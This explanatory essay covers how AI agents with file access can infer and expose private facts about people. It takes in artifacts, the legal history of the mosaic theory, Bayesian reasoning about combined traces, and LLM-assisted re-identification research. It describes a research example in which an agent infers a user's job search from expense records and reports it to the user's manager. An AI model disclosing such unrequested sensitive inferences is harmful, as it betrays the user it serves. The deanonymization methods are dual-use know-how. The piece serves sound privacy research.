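# What AI agents can infer about people from ordinary files

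## What an AI agent can read on an ordinary computer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. People install agents on their own computers to write software, sort documents and diagnose faults, and an agent running there can usually read whatever its user can. Much of that material consists of local artifacts, which are the caches, histories, logs and configuration files that programs leave on a machine as they run. A single artifact rarely reveals much about a person, but several together can point to an illness, a job search, a relationship or a pseudonym they write under.

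An agent can expose private facts about people in two ways. It may come across one while doing its user's task and mention it in the wrong place, without anyone intending harm. Or a person may direct an agent, either their own or one they have hijacked, to look for such facts. Both risks depend on how much the agent can open.

### How a file reaches the model

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent why the disk is full. A program on the user's computer sends the question to the model, along with a description of the tools the program offers. The model can only produce text, so it responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as list a folder or show a file. The local program carries out the call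 as an ordinary process under the user's account. The operating system checks whether that account may open the file, but it can't check why the file is being opened. The program then adds the output as text to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next step. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer.

An agent of this kind has ordinary file access, which means it can read whatever the user's own account can read, without administrator rights or any break-in. A database can restrict who sees which rows and columns, but Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that files usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open.

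In most products, the model runs in the cloud rather than on the user's machine. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a program that manages a conversation between a user and a model in the cloud. File content that enters the model's context therefore goes to the provider's servers, even when the agent has "no internet access". That restriction applies to the commands the agent runs, not to the connection between the local program and the model.

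An agent can use a file without sending all of it to the model. For example, a command can process a large log locally and add only a total to the model's context. Listing a folder sends names, sizes and dates even if the agent opens nothing. Some people run a model entirely on their own hardware, with programs such as Ollama or LM Studio, so the content need not leave the machine.

### Phones, desktops and the defaults of current agents

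On a phone, each app has its own storage, which other apps normally cannot open. Christodorescu's group explain that a permission system can work on Android because an app generally serves a single purpose. Its developer can therefore choose the permissions in advance and show them to the user at installation, and anyone who analyses the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed purpose, so the permissions it needs depend on what the user has just typed.

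Desktop operating systems protect users from one another, but do much less to protect one program from another when the same person runs both. A program can commonly read the whole home directory, which holds a person's documents, settings and application data. On macOS, however, a program may need separate permission to access folders such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads, according to Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code, its coding agent. Windows offers phone-like isolation for apps whose exact needs are known in advance. Wiesen considered this for Codex but rejected it because a coding agent runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs the work requires.

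By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine but can write only in the workspace, the folder where the user started it. On Windows, it now runs commands under separate accounts created for the purpose, which normally cannot read another user's profile folder. Wiesen reports that the setup therefore gives these accounts read access to the real user's profile, because the agent was designed to read as much as the user can. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* includes edits outside the workspace and commands that use the network among the actions that need a user's approval, but not reading outside the workspace. Users can limit what the agent reads by writing a custom permission profile that denies reads across the rest of the disk, and OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example.

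Claude Code only partly limits what the agent can read outside the folder where it starts. According to Anthropic, manual mode asks the user before the agent's file tools read anything outside that folder. But according to Anthropic's permissions guide, a fixed set of read-only shell commands, including ones that print and search files, runs without a prompt in every mode unless the user turns on a setting that blocks outside reads. Most sessions also no longer start in manual mode. As of late November 2026, sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* in May 2026, sandboxed commands could still read the entire computer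 by default, except for certain denied directories.

Desktop agents for the general public tend to start with limited access to files. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can reach only the folders that its user has connected. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, sessions run in the cloud, and Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens. (On individual plans, tasks that someone started on their own computer before October 6, 2026 continue to run there, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.) Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) described a preview in which agents work under their own accounts with access to a few personal folders, such as Documents and Pictures. Microsoft later clarified that agents do not get access even to those folders by default, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows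 11's AI agents will get access*.

When people grant an agent access folder by folder, how well they are protected depends on which folders they choose. Anthropic advises using a dedicated working folder for Cowork. It separately warns about letting the agent operate the screen, which the agent does by taking screenshots, and suggests blocking healthcare portals, banking and dating apps for this reason.

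Users also can't easily watch what an agent opens. Soldani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that the tool can now do more than one practitioner can supervise by attention alone, and that a single run can delegate work to up to a thousand copies of the agent.

### What software leaves behind

Almost every local artifact exists for a sensible reason, usually speed or convenience, and the programmer who added it was not thinking about biography.

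A browser keeps a history so that its user can find pages again, and a cache of images and scripts so that pages load faster the second time. Together they show what a person looks up and how often, such as a clinic's opening hours, a lender's rates or job vacancies. Clearing the history does not necessarily clear the cache. A cached item alone doesn't show that the person looked something up, because it may have come from an advertisement.

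The shell, the program into which people type commands, keeps a list of past commands to save retyping. A developer's list shows which projects they work on, which remote machines they use, and sometimes at what hours. It occasionally contains a password typed in the wrong place.

Operating systems and office programs also list recently opened files so that people can reopen them quickly. These lists contain only the files' names, not their contents, but a name alone can be revealing, and it may stay on the list after the file is deleted. For example, an agent may still find the name of a resignation letter that its author deleted last week.

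Applications save their settings so they can start up as the user left them. These settings include language, time zone and account names, as well as accessibility options, which can hint at a disability. The presence of a settings folder alone shows that someone installed the program, and a program for tracking blood sugar or prayer times has a fairly narrow group of users.

Cameras and phones write the time, the device and often the coordinates into each picture file, which lets photo software sort by date and place. An agent can use this data to infer where a person sleeps, when they travel and which addresses they keep going back to, without looking at the pictures.

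Mail and calendar programs keep local copies of messages and appointments so that they work offline and search quickly. The content often discloses a fact directly, such as an appointment with a named specialist, so an agent doesn't need to infer it. From the senders and times alone, an agent can also tell who is close to whom and when two people stopped writing to each other.

Version-control systems, which programmers use to save successive versions of a project, record the author's name, email address and the time of each change. Teams need this information to trace and undo errors. The same records also point to the author's employer, collaborators, working hours and side projects, and they preserve text that someone has since deleted.

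AI agents also create files of their own. They keep transcripts so that a user can resume an earlier session, and memory files so that the user doesn't have to repeat preferences and background. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026), which describes a toolkit for security teams, catalogues what four coding agents leave on a machine. Settings show which folders the user trusts and which outside services the agent can reach. Session indexes show when the person works and on what. Transcripts contain the user's requests, along with commands, snippets, debugging output and sometimes credentials. Kramer writes that these records together can reveal who the user is, what they are working on and which systems they can access. He adds that the records gather in one place activity that would otherwise be scattered across several applications.

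A browser history shows that someone visited a page about a disease but not why, whereas an agent's transcript may contain the person's question about their own test results. This record remains even when the model runs on the person's own computer. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed three popular programs for local models on clean Windows and Linux machines, used them, and then examined the disk and memory. He recovered prompt histories in plain text, and warns that such logs often hold medical or financial details that people typed believing the exchange was confidential.

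### Whose facts these are

An agent that reads a computer's files most obviously affects the user, the only person who agreed to its access, and then the user's family. Separate accounts give family members some protection, because Windows by default keeps one user out of another's profile. But many households share a single account, which mixes their records. An agent that works from a shared browser history can expose a teenager's searches to a parent. It can also attribute one person's illness to another, which may be as harmful as identifying the right person.

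Colleagues and correspondents have the least control over what an agent reads about them. Their messages are in someone else's mail cache, their names are in someone else's calendar and project records, and they never see a permission prompt. A person who confides a diagnosis to a friend by e-mail has no way of knowing that the friend's computer now runs an agent. Work computers raise the same problem on a larger scale because they hold material about clients, patients or staff. Anthropic cautions that folders someone connects on an employer's computer become reachable from cloud sessions.

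### Reading, concluding, disclosing, storing

When people speak of an agent "leaking" something, they often group together four events that can occur separately. In the earlier example of an agent looking into a full disk, suppose that a folder of ultrasound scans fills much of the space.

An agent reads a folder when the folder's name or contents enter the model's context. With a cloud model, reading includes sending this material to the provider, because that happens regardless of what the model infers from it.

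An agent draws a conclusion when it infers from the ultrasound scans that someone in the household is pregnant. It may never do so, since the task needs only file sizes, and the conclusion may be wrong, since doctors use ultrasound for many other things. Of the four events, this is the hardest to observe from outside, because a log of tool calls shows what an agent opened but not what the model inferred.

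The agent discloses the fact when its output or actions convey it to someone. Little harm may follow if only the user sees a line about large scan files, but if the agent puts the same line into a ticket for the company helpdesk, a colleague learns of a possible pregnancy. Lahjouji and Colaco list several ways an agent can disclose information besides its final answer, including the queries it issues, the arguments it passes to tools and the messages it exchanges with other agents.

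Storage means the material persists after the task, in a transcript, a memory file or an account on the provider's side. Storage can come before inference. A transcript can preserve a file's contents from the moment the agent reads it, and a later session can draw a conclusion from that copy. Lahjouji and Colaco note that what an agent writes to memory in one session can appear in another, to a different user. Deleting the original file does not remove what has been stored.

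## The mosaic effect

An agent can reach a conclusion about a person that appears in no file on the computer. Intelligence analysts have long done this by combining pieces of information that look harmless individually. This is usually called the mosaic effect, because the tiles of a mosaic form a picture only when seen together. US courts have argued about it for more than fifty years. The judges had spies and police officers in mind, but they faced two problems that also arise with AI agents. It is hard to tell when separate items reveal something in combination, and it is hard to keep the idea from justifying almost any restriction.

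### From state secrets to phone records

The US government first used the argument to keep information secret. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who planned to write about the agency. The judges thought courts were badly placed to decide which details were safe to publish, because what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter a great deal to someone who knows the surrounding facts.

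The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took up the idea in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency, the CIA and other agencies, along with three communications companies, over the interception of their messages. Judge Robb compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic, and the court let the government refuse to say whether it had intercepted the plaintiffs' messages.

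Agencies used the same argument against requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone ask for federal records. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold records, reasoning that the agency could best judge which details would help an adversary. Judge Williams recounts in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) that in 1982 FBI director William Webster published an article describing "Operation Mosaic", the bureau's test of how people could use innocuous-seeming information from FOIA releases. Someone later asked the FBI for its files on mosaic theory, and the court found that the bureau had not adequately explained how it handled the request.

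David Pozen, then a law student, published the first detailed study of the theory in the Yale Law Journal in December 2005. He defined it as the intelligence-gathering precept that separate items of little or no use to their holder can become significant in combination. Pozen found that agencies had pressed the argument harder after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that in over thirty years only one court on record had rejected it in a FOIA case. He called highly speculative mosaic claims "unfalsifiable" in theory and "unimpeachable" in practice.

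In 2010 the D.C. Circuit used the argument against the government in *United States v. Maynard*. Police had put a GPS tracker on the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded more than 2,000 pages of data on its movements over 28 days. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but following a car on public roads had not counted as a search. As Kerr (2012) explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, courts had always judged each step of an investigation separately, so there was no search unless one of the steps was a search by itself. The D.C. Circuit instead considered the 28 days as a whole. It reasoned that a stranger might see one of Jones's trips, but the chance of a stranger seeing all of them was "essentially nil", and together they revealed habits that no single trip could. The blog emptywheel,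 in *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, points out that the judges openly borrowed this reasoning from the secrecy cases, including the sentence about what seems trivial to the uninformed.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) because police had physically trespassed on the car, but five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that supported some version of the mosaic theory. Kerr thought they were making a mistake. He asked how many days of tracking make a mosaic, which methods of surveillance count towards the total, and whether the work of two separate agencies adds up. If tracking became a search after seven days and police saw a crime on day two, Kerr could not say whether a court should throw out the evidence from day two, which was lawful when the police collected it. He argued that judges who wanted to protect people from a new technology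 should rule that using it is always a search.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier, but it did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search. It considered a shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which arose from the robbery of a Virginia credit union. Police got a warrant requiring Google to produce location data for phones near the scene. Google first supplied an hour of data on 19 unnamed users, then two hours on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

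The government argued that two hours of movements disclose little about a person's life. It said a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that even one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private enough. She also rejected the idea that constitutional protection begins only once police have collected a minimum amount of data. She asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The Supreme Court therefore held that the police had conducted a search, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant made it reasonable.

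Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. The law firm Stevens & Lee writes in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the decision may in practice end the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it a modest extension of *Carpenter*. Stevens & Lee seem right about location data, since nobody needs to add up days of it when two hours are enough. The Court in effect did what Kerr had recommended in 2012. But it kept the concern behind the theory. Kagan reasoned that a two-hour request is intrusive partly because police can choose those two hours from a record of everywhere the phone has been.

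The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so *Chatrie* does not limit what a person's own AI agent may read. How far the ruling limits the government is also uncertain. Justice Alito wrote in dissent that search histories and payment logs remain unprotected under older precedents, although they can give a similarly detailed picture of someone's private life.

### A definition with three conditions

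None of these courts defined a mosaic precisely enough for someone to check whether a given set of records is one. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) do so in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, for an agent that draws on several tools. They assume that nobody is attacking the system. A user gives the agent a harmless instruction, *I*, and the agent's tool calls return a set of observations, *O*, made up of individual returns *o*₁ to *o*ₙ. One return might be a calendar entry and another a bank statement. *S* is a conclusion about the user that the task does not require. The expression (*I*, *O′*) ⊢ *S* means that the returns in some subset *O′*, read together with the instruction, support *S* with high confidence. The case counts as a mosaic if it meets three conditions:

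1. *S* is sensitive. It concerns something like the user's health, finances, legal troubles or search for a new job.
2. No single return supports it: (*I*, {*o*ᵢ}) ⊬ *S* for every *i*.
3. Some set of two or more returns does: there is a subset *M* of *O*, with at least two members, such that (*I*, *M*) ⊢ *S*.

Here, ⊢ stands for a judgment about evidence rather than logical proof, its usual meaning. Qiao and colleagues apply the same rubric to single returns and to combinations, and audit the verdicts. They also count the fewest returns an agent needs to both finish the task and infer *S*. This number is always at least two. On the benchmark they built from this definition, agents disclosed the conclusion in most cases.

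In the paper's example, an agent preparing a weekly expense report reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the same lunch, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. None of these alone shows that the user wants to leave. The agent combines them, infers that the user may be looking for another job, and says so in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

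Mosaic inference means reaching a sensitive fact from several items, none of which supports it alone. A fact is sensitive if its exposure could harm a person or break a reasonable expectation of privacy. An invented office worker, Dana, can help show how mosaic inference differs from related problems. The possible sensitive fact is that Dana is having hospital treatment.

If an agent repeats a hospital letter about Dana's next treatment session, that is direct disclosure, because the letter already states that Dana is in treatment. Dana might instead have written to a friend about nausea, needles and missing work every Tuesday, without mentioning treatment. A reader could infer the treatment from that message alone, so this isn't a mosaic either. In both cases, someone could protect Dana by finding the revealing item and keeping the agent away from it. That doesn't work with a mosaic, because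 a person who checks the files one by one will find nothing revealing in any of them.

An agent can also harm Dana without inferring anything. Suppose it compiles a page with her address, car, working hours and gym schedule, all of which it found stated somewhere. That page would be very useful to a stalker. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of harm in a case that the *Maynard* judges relied on. It let the FBI withhold compiled lists of people's criminal convictions, although each conviction was already on public record, because a ready-made list differs greatly from records that someone would have to hunt down. The three-condition definition does not cover such lists, so a rule based only on it would allow them.

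The definition also depends on what counts as one source. Qiao and colleagues count each tool return as one source. If a single command prints a hundred of Dana's messages, they all count as one source, so a conclusion drawn from five of them fails the test. The same conclusion would pass if the agent had opened those five messages separately. For ordinary files, it makes more sense to count each item as a source.

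### Three traces of Dana

An agent tidying Dana's laptop might find an untitled weekly calendar block, a cached map of parking near a hospital, and a record of a visit to the employer's page on leave. How strongly do these together suggest that Dana is having hospital treatment?

The answer depends first on how common such treatment is. Suppose 1% of people like Dana are having it, which gives starting odds of 1 to 99. Each trace has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the trace is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the ratio is 4 for the calendar block, 5 for the map and 6 for the leave page. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The calendar block raises the odds to 4 to 99, which is a probability of 4/103, or 3.9%.

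If the traces are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. The product of all three is 4 × 5 × 6 = 120, so the odds become 120 to 99 and the probability becomes 120/219.

| What the agent has seen | Likelihood ratio | Probability of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1% |
| Calendar block | 4 | 3.9% |
| Parking map | 5 | 4.8% |
| Leave page | 6 | 5.7% |
| Block and map | 20 | 16.8% |
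| Block and leave page | 24 | 19.5% |
| Map and leave page | 30 | 23.3% |
| All three | 120 | 54.8% |

Three traces that each imply about a 5% chance of treatment on their own can together make treatment more likely than not. Imagine 40,000 people like Dana, of whom 400 are patients. Suppose 40% of patients have such a calendar block, against 10% of everyone else. For the map the figures are 25% and 5%, and for the leave page 30% and 5%. These percentages give the likelihood ratios above. Twelve of the 400 patients will have all three traces, as will about ten of the 39,600 others, because each extra trace rules out a far larger share of the others than of the patients. Dana is therefore one of about 22 people with all three traces, 12 of whom are patients.

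Whether this is a mosaic under the definition depends on how much confidence counts as high. If "more likely than not" is enough, Dana's case qualifies, and all three traces are needed, because no two of them raise the probability above 24%. If the threshold is 90%, the combined likelihood ratio would have to be 891, and the agent would need another independent clue with a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 to reach that ratio. An agent can write that Dana "appears to be in treatment" at any of these levels of confidence.

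The result also depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a colleague has noticed that Dana looks unwell, and puts the chance of treatment at 20% before seeing any files. The leave page alone raises that estimate to 60%. A stranger would learn little from the same page, but for this colleague it is close to a disclosure. The judges in Marchetti's case made much the same point about foreign intelligence services. An agent therefore can't judge whether a detail is harmless without considering who will read it.

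### Traces that share a cause

The figure of 54.8% assumes that the traces are independent within each group, meaning that among patients, and separately among non-patients, having one trace does not make another more or less likely. The calendar block and the parking map probably do not meet this condition. For example, Dana might take a weekly evening class in a building beside the hospital, which would explain both.

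Suppose enough people have innocent weekly commitments near a hospital that 12.5% of non-patients with the calendar block also have the map, rather than the 5% expected if the two traces were independent. Both traces then occur together in 10% of patients and 1.25% of non-patients, so their joint likelihood ratio is 8 instead of 20. Once the agent has seen the block, the map only doubles the odds that the person is a patient, instead of multiplying them by five.

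With the leave page, the total is 8 × 6 = 48 and the probability is 48/147, or about 33%. The same twelve patients have all three traces, but so do about 25 other people. An agent that reported treatment for everyone with all three would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Even if its report about Dana were wrong, Dana would have to deal with an employer who believed it.

Treating related records as independent evidence is the usual way to become overconfident about ordinary files, because computers tend to record one event many times. A single booking can leave a confirmation e-mail, a calendar entry, a reminder, a map search, a browser history entry and a cached page. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who multiplies all six ratios as if the records were independent will raise a 1% probability to nearly 98%. If all six simply record the same booking, together they provide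 no more evidence than one of them, and the correct probability is 3.9%.

A language model can make this mistake without doing any arithmetic. If it writes that Dana's calendar, map and browser history "all point to" treatment, it presents them as three independent pieces of evidence, when two may reflect the same evening class. The sentence also sounds more careful than one that cites a single file. To check it, a reader has to ask what else could have produced each trace and whether one explanation covers several of them.

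Dependence between traces can also make evidence stronger. If Dana opened the parking map shortly before the calendar block in several weeks, the matching times are stronger evidence than the two traces would be separately. But they mainly support the claim that Dana goes to the area every week. They are much weaker evidence of whether Dana is a patient, a student at the evening class, a volunteer or someone visiting a relative.

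An agent that looks only for traces that support the claim will also miss evidence against it. Hospitals usually write to their patients. If only 30% of patients would have no hospital message in their mail, compared with nearly 100% of other people, then finding no such message in Dana's mail has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3. This would lower the probability from 33% to about 13%, provided the absence is independent of the other traces. A summary that lists the three suspicious files but omits the empty search would mislead readers.

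### If everything is a piece of some mosaic

The standard objection to mosaic arguments is that they let officials refuse to release anything, since any fact might reveal something harmful when combined with another. The person requesting the records can't easily reply, because they see neither the secret nor the other facts. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument for doing something.

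The same problem arises on a personal computer. If every file belongs to some mosaic, an agent should read no files, which would make it useless. Users given that advice may well ignore it and let the agent read everything.

The three conditions address part of this. Someone who wants to keep an agent away from Dana's calendar must name a sensitive conclusion, produce a particular set of items that supports it, and show that no single item does. Anyone else with access to the files can examine that set and disagree, for example by pointing out that the block and the map share a cause. Agencies in the secrecy cases often avoided this kind of check, partly because naming the conclusion would have revealed the secret. That reason doesn't apply to a user deciding what their own agent may read.

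However, the third condition requires only that a suitable set exists, which is easy to satisfy on a real computer. A machine with 100,000 files has about five billion pairs of files, and far more sets of three. For almost anyone, some of those sets will support a sensitive conclusion about them. Taken literally, the condition also allows irrelevant files, since Dana's three traces would support the same conclusion with a font cache added. This can be fixed by counting a file as part of the mosaic only if the set stops supporting the conclusion without it. That rule excludes the font cache and keeps all three of Dana's traces, at least if the traces are independent and "support" means making the conclusion more likely than not.

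The definition also needs to account for evidence against the conclusion. It is currently met if any subset of the observations supports the conclusion, even when the rest contradict it. Suppose the agent has also read an enrolment e-mail for Dana's evening class. The other three traces still meet the definition on their own, although nobody who had read all four items should believe that Dana is in treatment. A test of what the agent is entitled to conclude has to use everything the agent read. The smaller set still matters for privacy, because someone might receive those three items without the fourth.

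The conditions help least when the other pieces of information are outside the computer. They might be in a colleague's memory, a social media post or a company's records, and no one can list them all in advance. A claim that an item is dangerous because of what some unknown person might know is as hard to refute here as it was in the FOIA cases, but it may also be true, as the example of the colleague with a 20% suspicion shows.

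Even a well-supported mosaic claim doesn't determine which item to withhold. In Dana's case, hiding any one of the three traces keeps the probability below 24%, so there is no strong numerical reason to hide the calendar rather than the map. The choice has to depend on the task. An agent planning Dana's week needs the calendar, but not a cached parking map or a record of a visit to the leave page.

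## Re-identification from scattered traces

The agent on Dana's laptop knew whose laptop it was and had to infer a fact about her. Re-identification works in the other direction, starting with facts in records that carry no name and linking them to a particular person. It differs from guessing a characteristic such as age or income without establishing who the person is. Researchers have studied re-identification for decades and have a convenient unit for measuring how much each small detail contributes.

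### Identifying information in bits

A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as a postcode or birth date, that does not name a person but narrows down who they can be. If a share *p* of people match the detail, it carries −log₂ *p* bits of identifying information. A detail that half of all people match carries 1 bit, and one that a thousandth match carries about 10. Each bit halves the group that remains. About 8 billion people are alive, and halving that number 33 times leaves roughly one, so identifying one person takes about 33 bits. Identifying someone in a smaller group takes fewer, about 28 for a US resident and 2 for a member of a household of four.

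The standard example combines birth date, sex and postcode. As with Dana's traces, the bits add up only if the details are independent. Living in a US postcode (ZIP code) with 10,000 residents provides about 15 bits, since one American in 34,000 lives there. Sex adds 1 bit, and birth date adds nearly 15 if birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 dates. The total is about 31 bits, more than the 28 needed, but some residents will still share all three details by chance. There are 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so each resident shares a combination with 0.17 others on average, and about 84% of residents share theirs with no one. In a postcode with 30,000 residents, that share falls to 60%.

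Estimates from census data fall in the same range. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that these three details single out 87% of Americans, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with data from the 2000 census and got 63%. The gap matters less than it seems, because most people who are not unique share the combination with only a few others.

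Sweeney had shown that nameless hospital records from Massachusetts could be linked to names by joining them to the public voter register, which listed the same three details. That attack inspired k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a table to occur in at least *k* records. Publishers achieve this by deleting values or making them coarser, such as by replacing an age of 34 with "30 to 39". With *k* = 8, someone who knows all of a person's quasi-identifiers will find at least eight matching records, and so needs at least 3 more bits of information to pick out the right one.

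This protection has two well-known gaps. If all eight records list the same disease, the reader learns a person's disease without knowing which record is theirs. The publisher also has to decide in advance which columns an outsider might know. That is feasible for a hospital table with a few columns about age and address, but much harder for a list of everything a person has watched, visited or searched for.

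### Films, places and websites

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and told contestants that even a subscriber who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own record in the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an outsider would need to know to find a subscriber's record. They copied a few ratings and dates from a record, added errors, and had an algorithm search the dataset for the original. The algorithm scored every record by how well it matched, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if it scored clearly higher than the second best. With eight ratings, two of them wrong, and dates up to 14 days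 off, it could single out 99% of records. For 68%, two ratings were enough if the dates were accurate to within three days. Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, and those two ratings provided all but about 3.

Netflix had released only a sample of its records, so the algorithm might have matched someone to a stranger with similar tastes. To check for this, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and the algorithm usually reported no match. They also used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of some known users, and those records included films that suggested the users' politics.

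They concluded that a film rating becomes an identifier for anyone who happens to know that a particular person gave it, and no publisher can predict who that will be. A rating is not a quasi-identifier in general, because hundreds of people may have given the same one. The conclusion applies equally to files on a computer.

Location data gave a similar result. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which showed each person's nearest antenna hour by hour. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to distinguish 95% of people from everyone else in the data. The figure depends on the population. In phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points single out nearly 75% of people, and more points raise this only to about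 80%. A follow-up from de Montjoye's group, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, modelled larger populations and reached the conclusion in its title.

Browsing history comes closest to what an agent finds on a personal computer. Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Replication*, repeated a 2012 study with data from about 52,000 Firefox users who agreed to share two separate weeks of browsing. They reduced each history to the set of sites visited, ignoring how often and in what order. Using a list of about 10,000 popular sites, they found 48,919 different profiles, 99% of which belonged to a single user. Even when they used only the 100 most popular sites, 92% of the profiles they found were unique.

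Bird and her co-authors also tested whether they could use a profile to recognize the same user again. They could for about half of users who had visited at least 50 sites, and for over 80% of those who had visited at least 150. The median participant visited 34 sites in two weeks, and only about 7% visited more than 150. But an agent reading years of browsing history will usually have many more than 50 sites to work with.

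### Being unique is not being identified

These uniqueness figures show that a trace matches only one record in a particular dataset, not that anyone learned a name. Attaching a name requires a second source that contains both the name and some of the same details, as the voter register and the film database did. A person who is unique among 52,000 Firefox users may also match many others among all web users, since about 16 bits of information are enough to pick one person out of 52,000.

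This objection is correct, and "95% unique" should not be read as "95% identified". But people are less protected than the objection suggests, because their protection depends on how hard the second source is to find and search. For a long time, that work took a specialist who could write a matching algorithm, or an investigator with hours to spend on one target. Language models have greatly reduced the skill and time it requires.

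### What language models add

Lermen and colleagues divide re-identification into four stages. The first extracts details about a person, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby, from free text. The second searches a large pool of candidates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The third uses a model to reason over a shortlist and either pick the best match or abstain. The fourth calibrates confidence so the attacker can discard doubtful matches.

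The results report precision, the share of guesses that are right, and recall, the share of findable people whom the attack correctly finds. An attacker can raise precision by guessing only when confident, but this lowers recall, so a fair comparison between attacks uses their recall at the same precision.

Measuring either requires knowing the correct matches, which is hard when accounts are anonymous. For one dataset, Lermen and colleagues took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and had a model strip names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The attack then had to match the profiles to the accounts. For two other datasets, they split each Reddit user's comments into two artificial accounts. One dataset separated comments in the main film community from comments in smaller ones, and the other separated earlier comments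 from later ones, with a year's gap between them. The classical method was an adaptation of the Netflix attack.

| Matching task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision, language models | Recall at 99% precision, classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit user across film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit user across time | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

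At 90% precision, recall was about 54% on the first task and 8.5% on the second. The second task was hard because nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. For those who had mentioned ten or more, recall at 90% precision rose to 48%. The reasoning stage accounted for most of the recall on the first task, since embeddings alone reached just 4.4% at 99% precision. Recall fell fairly slowly as the pool grew, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, both at 90% precision.

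The classical method's near-zero scores somewhat exaggerate the gap between it and language models, because it was built for tables of ratings and here had to work from whatever a model could turn into one. It does well on actual ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. With eight known ratings, the classical method found at least 98% of targets, and agents running GPT-5 found 99%. With two ratings, the classical method found 56% to 60%, GPT-5 found 79% and Claude 4.5 found 53%. So the advantage of language models lies mainly in free text, where the classical method barely works and which makes up much of what people keep on their computers.

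Precision figures also need care, because in these tests every person searched for was in the pool. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for other cases. Let π be the share of people searched for who really have a match. Let TPR be recall, FMR the rate of wrong guesses about people who have a match, and FPIR the rate of guesses about people who have none. Then

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

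Suppose an attack correctly identifies 45% of the people who have a match (its recall) and names the wrong person for 0.5% of people, whether or not they have a match. If everyone has a match, about 99% of the names it gives are correct (its precision). If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 47%. Lermen and colleagues estimate that simpler versions of their attack could keep 90% precision with 9% recall if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate deserves little weight because it requires fewer than about one false guess per million people without a match, and their test included only 5,000 such people.

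Lermen and colleagues also tried the whole task on the open web, with no prepared pool of candidates. They gave a web-searching agent summaries of 338 Hacker News users, again with direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had published their own real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who described their past research, the agent appears to have named nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers could check this only by hand.

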